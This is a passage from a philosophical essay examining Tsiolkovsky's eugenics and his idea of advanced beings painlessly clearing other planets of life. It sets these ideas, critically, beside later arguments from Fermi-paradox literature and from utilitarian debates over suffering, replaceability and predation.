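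The harshest critic is Gely Salakhutdinov, who published *The Splendour and Misery of K. E. Tsiolkovsky* in Moscow in 2000, in an edition of 100 copies. He denies that Tsiolkovsky contributed anything to science or technology beyond popularising space travel. He says he discusses the philosophy only to finish with it for good, by exposing it as an inhumane kind of religion. He writes that communist ideology divided people into hostile classes and fascist ideology divided them into races, but that Tsiolkovsky went further by dividing everyone into better and worse and proposing to destroy the worse.

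Salakhutdinov claims that Tsiolkovsky went further than regimes that killed millions, and quotes him in support. But in the quoted passage Tsiolkovsky asks for "exceptional care" for violent, disabled and weak-minded people, and only then says that they should have no offspring. A plan to look after people until they die naturally does not go further than those regimes. Salakhutdinov promises in his introduction to quote Tsiolkovsky often, so that readers will not suspect him of misinterpreting the texts, but this quotation shows readers that he has misinterpreted Tsiolkovsky here.

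Sympathetic writers have considered the plan in the context of Tsiolkovsky's cosmic philosophy as a whole. The longest such study is probably Vera Alekseeva's *K. E. Tsiolkovsky: The Philosophy of Cosmism* (2007), a 320-page book that offers a new view of his non-scientific writings and was published with support from the Kaluga regional government. The editors of the online Russian texts also regard his philosophy as a teaching about the meaning of life that people come to understand through moral practice.

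The case for this reading is better than Salakhutdinov allows. Tsiolkovsky rejects killing in text after text. He wants no revenge on criminals, and by his own theory he might one day live as any of the people he describes. But his compassion does not answer the charge of eugenics, because it is his reason for wanting to sterilise people. He believes this would spare their children, and the atoms that would have formed them, a miserable life. If anything, the cosmic setting makes the plan more extreme, since it gives him a reason to end imperfect life everywhere rather than just reduce it in one country.

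The argument among Russian scholars has been bitter. Hagemeister reports that critical work on Tsiolkovsky meets "a wall of resistance" in Russia, and gives Salakhutdinov's books as the main example. Before publishing, Salakhutdinov heard objections from members of the Academy of Sciences commission on Tsiolkovsky's legacy, whom he thanks for their comments. He accepted some and discusses the ones he rejected in an appendix. He also agrees with Vadim Kaziutinsky, whom Hagemeister calls an apologist, that nearly all the main ideas of the cosmic philosophy contain deep contradictions.

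Salakhutdinov's most persuasive point is that Tsiolkovsky's standard for being perfect enough to have children keeps rising. He quotes a passage in which society will eventually demand thousands of years of life, beauty, the highest intelligence, angelic virtue and omnipotence, and "everything else will be rejected". A person can be safely inside the boundary of a class or a race, however arbitrary that boundary is, but no human being who has ever lived, including any member of the supreme council, would meet this standard.

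## Clearing other planets and sparing the Earth

Tsiolkovsky believed that the inhabitants of older planets already meet this standard and impose it on their neighbours. He explains how in *Cosmic Philosophy* (1935).

### What older beings do to younger planets

Stars differ enormously in age, so Tsiolkovsky expects their planets to be at every stage of development. Some are still too hot for life, others have only primitive organisms, and some are billions of years ahead of the Earth. From this alone, he admits, one would conclude that miserable life is as common in the universe as perfect life. He rejects that conclusion because he thinks the most advanced beings would not leave the others as they found them:

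1. The inhabitants of the oldest planets went through the pains of evolution themselves and want to spare other planets the same.
2. They can reach those planets. Travel between planets is as easy for them as a railway journey is for us. Travel between stars takes thousands of years, but they live for thousands of years.
3. They can produce as many perfect descendants as they like, millions of times faster than people on Earth can.
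4. When they find a world with primitive animals, they destroy this life and replace it with their own kind.
5. Imperfect life therefore survives on a few planets at most, and is as hard to notice as a speck of dust on a white field.

In the English version of the fourth step, they destroy animal life "as much as possible without suffering", which could be read as destroying as much of it as they can. The Russian phrase, *po vozmozhnosti bez muchenii*, means "without torment, as far as possible". Tsiolkovsky wants the destruction to be painless but allows that it may not be.

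Astronomers have since found good evidence for Tsiolkovsky's claim about ages. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. He also reports estimates that a civilisation could settle the whole galaxy in one million to 100 million years. If intelligent life arises easily, some civilisation has had plenty of time to do what Tsiolkovsky describes.

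But it may not arise easily. Tsiolkovsky made his case for it in *Planets are inhabited by living creatures* (1933), where he points out that planets everywhere consist of the same matter, feel the same gravity and receive the same kinds of light. He says one may deny life on 50, 70 or even 90 per cent of Earth-like planets, but not on all of them. Let N be the number of such planets and p the chance that life arises on any one of them:

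expected number of inhabited planets = N · p

Tsiolkovsky puts the number of planets, N, at 10¹⁵. If the probability p that life arises on a given planet is one in ten, about 10¹⁴ planets have life. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the expected number is 0.00001, and the Earth is very probably alone. Nobody knows what p is. The fact that life arose here does not help much in estimating it, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life arose.

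### Days against millions of years

Tsiolkovsky asks whether clearing a planet is cruel and answers that leaving it alone would be much worse, because its animals would go on killing one another in agony for millions of years. He says it is millions of times better for the visitors to end all this suffering in a few years, "even days", and put happy, rational life in its place.

He seems to get this figure by comparing the two lengths of time. If the suffering would have lasted five million years and the clearing takes five, the ratio is a million to one. But a day on which every animal dies may be much worse than an ordinary day in the wild. So let T be the number of years for which the animals would otherwise have suffered, d the length of the clearing in years, and k the number of times worse the clearing is than ordinary life. The clearing reduces suffering if

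k · d < T

The table sets T at five million years and measures all suffering in ordinary years on that planet. For ending reproduction, it assumes that the animals' numbers fall steadily to zero and that the survivors suffer as much as before.

| What the visitors do | How long it takes | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 million years | 5,000,000 |
| Kill every animal, with each day a million times worse than usual | 3 days | 8,200 |
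| Stop all breeding and let the animals die naturally | 50 years | 25 |
| Kill every animal, with each day a thousand times worse than usual | 3 days | 8 |

Anyone who finds the argument attractive should worry that, by its calculation, clearing the planet is far better than doing nothing even if the visitors are extremely brutal. Tsiolkovsky's condition that they avoid torment as far as possible hardly affects the result, so visitors who burned every animal alive could defend themselves with the same calculation.

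The result depends much more on his assumption that the animals' lives are bad on balance. If those lives are good, the visitors destroy five million years of happiness instead of preventing five million years of misery. Tsiolkovsky mentions only how the animals kill one another, which is little evidence of what the rest of their lives are like. A deer may graze for years before a wolf catches it. But many species produce thousands of young that die within days, and it's very hard to know how to weigh the good against the bad.

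Tsiolkovsky could reply that even contented animals should be replaced by much happier beings. But those beings hardly need the planet. In *The Living Universe* (1923), he says that the Sun's energy could feed two billion times as many beings as the Earth does, and he proposes that they live in artificial dwellings in space. Settlers who left one Earth-like planet to its animals would therefore reduce their potential population by about one part in two billion, so nearly all the happiness he attributes to clearing the planet could exist without clearing it.

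### Dying out or being killed

According to the table, ending reproduction would prevent almost as much suffering as a quick killing, and Tsiolkovsky usually recommends this method. In *The Living Universe*, the settlers of other solar systems let imperfect beings die naturally and painlessly without offspring. He calls this a merciful judgement that benefits the condemned, who will return to life as something better. Belgorodsky finds the same policy in *Scientific Ethics*, where the perfect beings care for the imperfect in every way while they live, denying them only offspring. Belgorodsky still considers the policy an ethical error, which he blames on the morality of the period.

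A species that stops breeding survives until its last member dies. For elephants this would take sixty or seventy years, and for bowhead whales perhaps two centuries. If other planets have animals that live this long, clearing those planets within a few years, let alone days, would require killing the animals.

In *Cosmic Philosophy*, Tsiolkovsky says in a single sentence that the visitors end the suffering within days and that happy, rational life replaces it in that time. His perfect beings could breed fast enough for this, since at a million times the human rate a generation of 25 years would take about 13 minutes. On a more charitable reading, the visitors might let the animals live, separate predators from prey, feed them all, relieve their pain and then wait. But waiting is hard to fit into a few days, so he probably had killing in mind, or did not notice that he had changed the method.

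The visitors also have no reason to hurry, because they have travelled for thousands of years to get there and will live for thousands more. Waiting two centuries for the last whale to die would be a short delay for them, and they could make its life comfortable in the meantime.

Tsiolkovsky had avoided most of this difficulty in *The Living Universe* (1923). There, when perfect beings first spread through the Milky Way, life elsewhere has evolved no further than plants and molluscs, which he considers wholly unconscious. If he is right, destroying them hurts nobody and prevents future suffering. This is a better argument than the one he gave in 1935, though it would fail for any planet with something like an octopus, which is a mollusc and very probably feels pain.

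In a much worse supporting example, he says that apes and "lower races" could also produce rational descendants eventually, but that higher races displace them, and that this is more sensible than waiting. The remark does not fit his later plan for a world community open to every people. It also has nothing to do with suffering, since the people he regards as lower lose their place simply because others can fill it sooner.

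### What happens to present-day people

In *Cosmic Philosophy*, Tsiolkovsky says that in a billion years nothing imperfect, such as present-day plants, animals and man, will remain on Earth. He expected people to change much sooner, writing in *Creatures of higher levels of development than humans* (1933) that within 1,000 or 10,000 years man will be "a different creature, a higher type".

The disappearance of people like us need not harm anyone. If each generation has children who differ slightly from their parents, it will eventually happen without anyone having lost a life or a child. But Tsiolkovsky also wanted to speed it up by denying many people children.

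He describes a more sudden end in *The Living Universe*, where he says the Earth is probably an experiment by higher beings. They help a planet that shows promise. If a planet turns out hopelessly bad, they end its life out of pity and because it is barren, much as a chemist clears away the traces of a failed experiment. Tsiolkovsky hopes the Earth will succeed, but he says its population would gain even from its "liquidation", because living again as higher beings is better than our sad existence.

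So Tsiolkovsky was willing to apply his reasoning about animals to all of humanity. In the 1935 essay he is more confident that the Earth will produce valuable results, arguing that the higher beings would not otherwise have left it to develop on its own. He no longer mentions what they would do if it disappointed them. In both essays, the higher beings spare people for what their descendants may become, not for their own sake.

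### The presidents of the cosmos

Tsiolkovsky expects humanity to become something like a single powerful being under a president, who will be the best of all people in body and mind. The populations of other planets organise themselves in the same way. Each solar system then unites, and neighbouring suns form a union because they need to warn one another about exploding stars. Unions combine into larger unions without end, because the universe is infinite. He asks how high the hundredth or thousandth president must be if even an ordinary citizen of the cosmos is incomprehensibly high for us.

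He says little about how anyone becomes president. The Russian phrase *nauchno izbrannyi* can mean "scientifically elected" or "scientifically chosen", so there may not be a vote. In his plan for the Earth, electors could expel the people they had sent to a higher council. He mentions no such power for the cosmos, perhaps because he thought that beings so perfect would not need it.

If a local president wrongly ordered the clearing of a planet, a president of higher rank could presumably cancel the order, though Tsiolkovsky never says so. But no message travels faster than light, so an appeal to a higher president 1,000 light years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and the answer would take another 1,000 to come back. The clearing takes days, so in practice whoever reaches the planet makes the decision.

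Faster messages would help only if the higher president might disagree with the lower one. Tsiolkovsky thinks all perfect minds reach the same conclusion about imperfect life, so if that conclusion were wrong, every rank would be wrong. Nobody speaks for the planet's inhabitants either. In *The Living Universe*, only the higher beings know whether the Earth is producing what they hoped for. Tsiolkovsky accepts this because he is sure these beings give only the best.

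According to an introduction to the Russian edition of *Cosmic Philosophy*, one of Tsiolkovsky's three definitions of God was the president of the highest organisation of higher beings. If the ranks have no end, there is no highest organisation, and God in this sense does not exist. But even lower-ranking presidents would be powerful and good enough to raise an old religious question.

### Why the Earth suffers

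Tsiolkovsky's view that perfect beings govern nearly the whole universe raises the question of why they let the Earth suffer. Theologians ask a similar question about God, which they call the problem of evil. Belgorodsky reads Tsiolkovsky's answer as a theodicy, an attempt to show that a good ruler could have reasons for allowing evil.

In Tsiolkovsky's account, the higher beings leave a small number of promising planets alone and wait for their "fruits", because some perfect life degenerates and new life must replace it. The most advanced planets may also be ahead only because they are older, so a younger planet might eventually produce something better. In *The Living Universe*, he adds that without new life from these planets, all rational life in the Milky Way might fail and give way to madness.

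He tries to show there that the cost is negligible. He supposes that 1,000 planetary systems in the Milky Way are developing on their own at any time, each with a billion imperfect beings, and that a billion systems each support 10²¹ perfect ones:

beings who suffer = 10³ × 10⁹ = 10¹²

beings who are happy = 10⁹ × 10²¹ = 10³⁰

The happy outnumber the unhappy by 10¹⁸ to one. This ratio assumes a billion unhappy beings on Earth, which is too low even without counting animals, but correcting the figure would hardly change the ratio. By the averaging argument, an atom can therefore expect almost no suffering.

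Tsiolkovsky calls the suffering of a trillion miserable beings imperceptible in the ocean of cosmic happiness, but they still feel it, however many happy beings live elsewhere. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov refuses to accept a universal harmony if it requires the torture of one child. Tsiolkovsky could answer that the child's atoms will enjoy that harmony for ever, but this would compensate the child only if she is her atoms. Ivan also objects to the bargain even if everyone is happy at the end.

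A more practical objection is that the higher beings could surely get their fruit with less pain. Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1923 that they sometimes intervene invisibly to correct and guide life on the planets they have spared. Such beings could have got rid of smallpox, and it is hard to see what humanity would have lost. Belgorodsky quotes Tsiolkovsky's view that only heavy suffering can reform people and lead them to something better. Even if this is true of people, it cannot explain the pain of animals that lived long before humans.

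Tsiolkovsky makes the problem harder for himself in *Cosmic Philosophy* by saying he believes that someone answers reasonable and moderate appeals to higher powers, especially from people who have won their favour and really need help. He tells of a very kind man who always received help in his troubles, which the man thought came from dead relatives, until he asked for it only as an experiment. If higher beings help this man, they have no general policy of leaving the Earth alone, and Tsiolkovsky has to explain why they ignore so many people in greater need. In 1923 he had admitted that he did not quite understand why the ruling reason of the universe could not avoid such a hard road.

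### Why nobody has seen the visitors

The Earth's exemption also explains why such powerful neighbours have never shown themselves. In *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*, Tsiolkovsky discusses two objections to his belief in them, that they would have visited the Earth and that they would have given us some sign of their existence.

Tsiolkovsky replies that extraterrestrials may still come, and that our instruments are too weak to detect their signs. He adds that they know people will eventually prove that other planets are inhabited. He thinks most of humanity is not ready for the news, which might set off religious massacres (*pogromy*, the Russian name for the mob attacks on Jews in the Russian Empire). If the visitors came, people might take them for rivals, attack them and die in a hopeless fight, which the visitors cannot want.

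Tsiolkovsky then compares us with lower animals. He says that people do not visit wolves, venomous snakes or gorillas but only kill them, and that the perfect beings do not want to do the same to us. Two years later, he describes the perfect beings killing the animals of other planets. He also says that we are as far below them as lower animals are below us, so our present level of development cannot be the reason they spare us.

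Tsiolkovsky also says we should be patient because the peoples of Australia and America waited many thousands of years before Europeans arrived. This comparison weakens his case, since disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas after the Europeans came. Their history illustrates what he says happens to less advanced planets, which gives us little reason to look forward to a visit.

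The two objections are now known as the Fermi paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the name to a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" One person there remembered him suggesting that travel between stars might be impossible or not worth the effort. In 1975, the astronomer Michael Hart became the first to publish the argument that there are no visitors because there is nobody to visit us. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977. Gray also mentions Stephen Webb's suggestion of a fairer name, the "Tsiolkovsky-Fermi-Viewing-Hart paradox".

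Tsiolkovsky's share of the credit is less clear. He introduces the first objection with "We are told", so others had evidently made it before him. English-speaking astronomers know of his replies largely through *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence* by Lytkin et al. (1995), who explain that his ideas about extraterrestrials were only then getting full recognition, because his late works had become available. Ćirković says that Tsiolkovsky was the first to discuss the problem in print, although the 1933 essay, a typescript, apparently went unpublished in his lifetime.

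Ćirković may be right anyway. In *Love for Oneself*, which Tsiolkovsky did publish in 1928, he grants that there may be beings with better minds than his. "But where are they?" he asks. They do not come to our aid, and "the mind of heaven is silent". He is urging readers to trust their own reason rather than discussing astronomy, but he asks Fermi's question 22 years before Fermi. He also published an answer in 1930, since *Scientific Ethics* already includes the exempt planets.

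### A zoo or a nursery

Tsiolkovsky's answer resembles the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973 and which holds that advanced civilisations deliberately leave the Earth alone as a kind of nature reserve. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, credit Tsiolkovsky with anticipating this idea and quote his hope that humanity might develop "a new and wonderful stream of life" to renew that of the higher beings.

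The most similar version, which *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists among Ball's variants, treats the whole Earth as a laboratory experiment. But Ball's observers want knowledge, whereas Tsiolkovsky's want descendants to replace their own failing populations, so "nursery" might describe his Earth better than "zoo". Ball's hypothesis also doesn't require anyone to destroy the life on other planets.

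The zoo hypothesis is still under discussion. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) treats it as the most plausible explanation for why we have found no other civilisations if they have been common; the alternative is that they have been very rare or absent. The paper also raises the main objection, that many independent civilisations would have no reason to follow the same rules. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) adds that a single civilisation could end the arrangement by interfering, so control would have to pass from one ruling power to the next without a break.

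In Tsiolkovsky's *The Living Universe*, the first perfect species settles most of the Milky Way before any other is ready, and its reason prevails everywhere. But he also calculates that a perfect population dies out about every 1,000 years and is replaced by newly evolved life. Life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, so there would have been about four million replacements in that time, and every new population must have agreed to leave the Earth alone. He expects this only because he thinks perfectly rational beings always want the same thing.

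The stars present a further difficulty. Tsiolkovsky asks in *Cosmic Philosophy* what endless blazing suns would be for if the universe were not full of life, and why their energy should go to waste. He also says that advanced populations use all the energy of their suns. But nobody has used the starlight that reaches us. If perfect beings had surrounded a billion stars and caught their light, those stars would look dim and give off mostly heat. Astronomers have looked for galaxies in which a civilisation uses energy on this scale, and Ćirković reports that they have found none. A policy of not visiting the Earth would not explain their absence. Tsiolkovsky could say that the higher beings also disguise the stars, but then no observation could count against his claim.

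### The exception and the rule

Tsiolkovsky defends clearing planets by arguing that ending suffering is millions of times better than letting it continue. But he also defends sparing the Earth, because what it produces may be worth the suffering. The same might have been true of any of the cleared planets, so he has to explain how the higher beings can tell which ones to spare.

Tsiolkovsky says that the spared planets are the promising ones. But in his own 1923 account, the higher beings usually arrive to find only plants and molluscs, and at that stage a promising planet would look much like any other. They are also trying to find something better than themselves, which they might not recognise in advance.

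Their best policy might be to choose at random which planets to spare. A fairly small sample may be enough, just as someone who wants one outstanding apple tree does not need to grow every pip. Suppose that the quality of the beings whom planets eventually produce follows a bell curve, as human height does. The best of 1,000 planets would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion about 6. The higher beings would have to let a million times as many planets suffer to get a lead not quite twice as large. A small sample makes less sense if a very few planets produce incomparably better beings, because 1,000 planets would almost certainly not include one of them.

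Sampling would make the exception consistent with the rule, but it would change the reason for the rule. The higher beings would clear a planet because its animals suffer and because they already have enough planets on trial. Tsiolkovsky could not decide whether to clear a planet just by comparing a few days with millions of years. He would also need to know what the planet might have become, which no one could find out once it was cleared.

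The Earth would have been a hard case. Visitors 100 million years ago would have found dinosaurs eating one another, and some small mammals that showed no sign that their descendants would be capable of philosophy. By Tsiolkovsky's argument about days and millions of years, the visitors should have cleared the planet.

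## Later arguments for ending suffering by ending lives

Tsiolkovsky's visitors end life on a planet to replace it with better life. Two generations earlier, the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann (1842–1906) had hoped that conscious beings would end life everywhere without replacing it. Since the 1950s, philosophers have discussed both ideas, usually as a test of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being.

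Three of Tsiolkovsky's premises recur in these arguments: preventing suffering outweighs other goods, one may replace a life with a better one, and death does no harm. He relied on each of them at some point, but most of the other writers accept only one or two.

### A common resolve to stop existing

Von Hartmann made his proposal in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), and the University of Utah has put long extracts from an English translation online. His argument runs roughly as follows:

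1. A single unconscious Being underlies everything. It wills the world into existence, and it feels every creature's pleasure and pain through that creature's brain.
2. Willing always brings more pain than pleasure. People think otherwise because they expect happiness now, after death or in some future society, and all these expectations are illusions.
3. The best attainable state is therefore the absence of pain, which requires all willing to stop.
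4. One person's death achieves nothing, because the Being goes on willing in everyone else.
5. The extinction of humanity achieves nothing either, because the Being would produce people or something like them again.
6. The misery ends only if most of the will in the universe turns against itself at the same moment.

He thought humanity could do this if it contained most of the mind in the universe, if it longed for non-existence, and if its peoples could communicate well enough to decide together. He considered the first condition achievable because people were already crowding out the animals and plants they had no use for, and better farming would let the population grow far beyond its 1.3 billion. Tsiolkovsky also wanted people to crowd out these animals and plants, so the two programmes might have looked much alike for centuries.

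Von Hartmann adds that part of humanity would be enough, provided it contained more than half of the mind active in the universe. Everyone else, and every animal, would then disappear without having agreed. He could reply that the majority wrongs nobody, since one Being feels "my and thy pain". But the Being would then be overruling nearly half of itself, which would still want to live.

Von Hartmann's second step is also hard to test, because he treats anyone who claims to be happy as the victim of an illusion. There is no evidence that stars depend on anybody's will, but he asked readers to take this part only as a hint that such an ending was conceivable.

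Tsiolkovsky agreed with von Hartmann that life would return to an emptied Earth. Von Hartmann therefore looked for a way to abolish the whole cosmos, but Tsiolkovsky thought the cosmos had no end, so he looked for creatures good enough to occupy it permanently.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the view that minimizing suffering is the only moral aim. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, objected to this view with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. If he does not use it, people will suffer at least some toothache and illness before they die. Using it would therefore reduce suffering, so under negative utilitarianism it is his duty.

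Smart thought that this would obviously be wicked. He added that, on the same theory, a painless killing benefits the victim, and a state could license it. The theory includes Tsiolkovsky's premise about suffering in its most extreme form, which implies that a painless death is harmless. It gives no reason to replace the lives that are ended, because on this theory happy replacements would add nothing of value.

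Popper also had a principle against tyranny, which the ruler seems to break. Smart replied that even benevolent tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that this weapon would leave nobody alive to suffer it. His reply works only if tyranny is wrong purely because of its results. If people have a right not to have a ruler end their lives, the ruler violates it even though nobody survives.

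Some defenders have changed the theory instead. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases it on frustrated needs rather than on suffering alone, so that it need not require ending all sentient life. This can work only if frustrating people's needs by killing them is worse than all the later frustration their deaths would prevent.

Knutsson (2017), a philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, replies differently. He questions whether Smart's example gives anyone a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. If the ruler could kill everyone and create new beings with slightly more well-being in total, traditional utilitarianism would make the killing right, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson had described a similar argument in 1984, but Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned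 it since, while they kept citing Smart's.

The following table compares these theories with Tsiolkovsky's ethics, using invented figures. The last column divides the total by the time for which anyone feels anything. That time is 100 units if everyone lives and 500 units with the replacements.

| What the ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
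| Leaves everyone alive | 140 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Kills everyone and creates happier beings | 1,060 | 60 | 1,000 | 2 |

A negative utilitarian would choose to kill everyone and create nobody. She would consider replacement, which means killing everyone and creating others in their place, the worst option because it involves the most suffering. A traditional utilitarian would choose replacement, and so would someone who, like Tsiolkovsky, wanted the best average life for an atom.

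Knutsson finds killing beings to replace them with happier ones much harder to defend than killing to prevent harm, which people sometimes accept, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder others. This seems right, but negative utilitarianism also requires killing everyone in a near-paradise to prevent one brief pain, and the police shooting is not comparable to that.

He replies that the inhabitants of the near-paradise have no positive well-being to lose, because positive well-being does not exist. He says that he has mainly felt relief at the high points of his own life. Many people would describe their own high points differently, and he admits that he is unsure what more one can say at this point.

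His main point, which does not depend on this reply, is that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler has to explain why the replacing ruler is not an equally good reason to reject traditional utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism. He has proposed new objections that he thinks have no counterparts, but the Center's reply argues that they do.

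### Why Tsiolkovsky did not want an empty universe

Tsiolkovsky often sounds like a negative utilitarian, especially when he compares a few days of killing with millions of years of agony. But if his perfect beings never suffer, a negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer a universe full of them to an empty one. Tsiolkovsky strongly preferred the full one, so he must have thought happiness is good in itself.

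Tsiolkovsky's theory of the atom also rules out the peace of non-existence that von Hartmann wanted. In this theory, an atom never feels non-being and passes straight to its next life, so the only way to help it is to make that life a good one.

Tsiolkovsky also thought that nearly all the universe was already happy, so emptying it would destroy enormous happiness to remove very little misery. A pessimist such as von Hartmann would see no such loss.

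The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö comes much closer to Tsiolkovsky. In a 2016 newspaper article, which Knutsson translates in part, he argues that if wiser and more peaceful beings could live far better lives than ours, we should step down in their favour. He expects genetically improved people to come first and artificial minds later, and he imagines a night sky in which every point of light is somebody blissful. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may mean a peaceful, gradual succession, and knows of no text in which Tännsjö favours killing and replacing all humans.

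Tännsjö asks people to make way for others. Tsiolkovsky tells them that they will be those others, which makes the sacrifice sound much easier.

### The pig and the demand for bacon

In 1896 the English essayist Leslie Stephen made fun of vegetarians by writing that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Without bacon, nobody would breed pigs. In *Taking Life*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument. *Against Animal Replaceability*, a paper that opposes the argument, states it more carefully as the claim that killing an animal with a good life ahead of it is permissible if this leads to the creation of another that would not otherwise exist and whose life will be at least as good.

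The argument assumes that it does not matter who has a good life, as long as somebody does. Singer compares such animals to vessels, and says that breaking one does no harm if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist apart from the being that feels it.

It also assumes that the animals have good lives, which is hard to judge even for farm animals. Knutsson reports that two specialists rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They roughly agreed about caged hens, at −8 and −7, but for chickens raised for meat one gave 3 and the other −8. Tsiolkovsky had no good reason to be so confident about animals on planets nobody had seen if experts can disagree this much about a bird they have studied.

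Singer accepts replacement for animals that are conscious but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. Such an animal makes no plans for tomorrow, so killing it painlessly in its sleep frustrates none of its desires. A self-aware being usually wants to go on living, and the birth of another does not make up for ending its life. A commentator on his chapter objects that a cow walking towards greener grass also wants something in the future, and killing her on the way would frustrate that desire.

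The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that Singer could protect people in this way. At the time, Singer was a preference utilitarian, meaning he thought we should satisfy as many preferences as possible. Hart asked why creating and satisfying new preferences in a replacement could not outweigh the victim's wish to live. Singer answered that a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it merely cancels the debt. On this view, having plenty of water is no reason to make ourselves thirsty.

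But everyone dies with some wishes unsatisfied, so on this view every birth leaves a debt and it would be better if nobody had ever been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer added that some kinds of life have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. He thinks a universe of people who enjoy love, work and music is better than one that contains no feeling.

In December 2025 the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argued that this addition defeats Singer's purpose. Let W be the weight of one person's wish to go on living, v the impersonal value of each new life, and n the number of new lives that her death would make possible. If the two kinds of value can be weighed against each other, killing her is right once

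n · v > W

However large W is, enough new people will outweigh it. If Singer replied that impersonal value never outweighs a preference, then it could not outweigh the unsatisfied wishes in a child's life either, and having children would be wrong.

Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, concedes that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of the combination. He says he has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, but he declines to answer his critics in detail. The change does not solve the problem because, as McMahan points out, the problem depends on whether a utilitarian counts the well-being of beings who will exist only if someone creates them. If she does, people are replaceable, whether she measures well-being by preferences or by pleasure.

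McMahan's own solution is a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks extreme conditions could override this constraint, but probably never will in practice. He accepts that some animals are replaceable, because their interest in future life is weak and their moral status is low.

Tsiolkovsky drew a similar line between people and animals, and he too would exchange a life for a better one. But his premise that death does no harm also applies to people, which removes the protection that Singer and McMahan want to give them. He also believed that the victim's atoms will live again, a benefit that Stephen's argument does not offer the pig. The atoms will not live in the next pig, which grows from its own food, but some will become part of whoever eats the bacon, which Tsiolkovsky would have considered a better life for them.

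### Predators and their prey

As early as 1824, the English animal advocate Lewis Gompertz suggested that the extinction of carnivorous species would not be bad. McMahan defends a similar view in the National Humanities Center's *The Meat Eaters* (2010). He asks whether people should let carnivores gradually die out and replace them with new plant-eating species, or genetically alter them so that their descendants eat plants, if either could be done without major drawbacks.

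McMahan argues that suffering is bad for an animal whether a person or a lion causes it. In his view, people have a stronger duty not to cause suffering than to prevent it, but they still have some reason to prevent it. Many people think every species has a value of its own that a new species could not replace. McMahan replies that the boundaries between species are not sharp, and that it is hard to see why donkeys as a group should have a special value that mules lack merely because donkeys can breed. He concludes that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species, provided it does not cause more harm than it prevents.

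That condition is the weak point. McMahan points out that without predators, plant-eaters might multiply until they starved, and he says it would be unwise to attempt any such change with our present knowledge. His conclusion is therefore about what to hope and prepare for, and it does not justify killing predators now.

Predators may also be the smaller part of the problem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta have both emphasised that many animals have large numbers of young, most of which soon die. If a pair of frogs lays 10,000 eggs in a lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the young survive to replace their parents. Removing their predators would let the population grow for a while, but once the pond was full, nearly all the young would again die, from hunger or disease. Only fewer births would change this. How much these deaths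 matter depends on how early in life a tadpole can suffer, which nobody knows.

One reader of the National Humanities Center essay asked why McMahan did not go further and argue for painlessly eliminating all animal life. McMahan can reply that he thinks it is good for animal life to continue. Tsiolkovsky did not share that view, and he did argue for painlessly eliminating animal life.

McMahan is willing to replace one species with another, but he does not share the premise that death does no harm. He counts the deaths of a species' members among the bad effects of its extinction. To show that extinction need not harm them, he imagines a chemical in their food that makes them sterile and lengthens their lives. This is almost exactly what Tsiolkovsky meant by elimination without suffering, except that McMahan adds longer life as compensation.

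### Redesigning the animals

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to end animals' suffering without eliminating the animals. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he proposes eventually using genetic engineering to abolish the biological basis of suffering in all sentient life. Animals' well-being would still vary, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

One objection is that pain protects animals from injury. Pearce replies that a warning need not hurt. An animal that normally feels wonderful could avoid a thorn because touching it feels somewhat less wonderful. This is coherent, and a thermostat shows that a system can respond to danger signals without pain. But nobody has shown that a gazelle with such a mind would run fast enough, and contented gazelles would still need some way to limit births.

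Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he also has to answer Smart's argument about the ruler. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* considers the objection that the easiest way to abolish suffering would be to blow up the world. Knutsson cites Pearce's reply that people might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, which they could not do if they had destroyed themselves. This is a good practical reason not to destroy the world, but under this argument people matter only as rescuers, and it would not apply if there were nobody elsewhere to rescue.

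Pearce shares Tsiolkovsky's premise about suffering but does not need his other two premises. Redesigning animals does not require anyone to kill or sterilise those alive today. It does replace animals in one sense, because a lion born from edited cells is a different lion from the one that would otherwise have been born.

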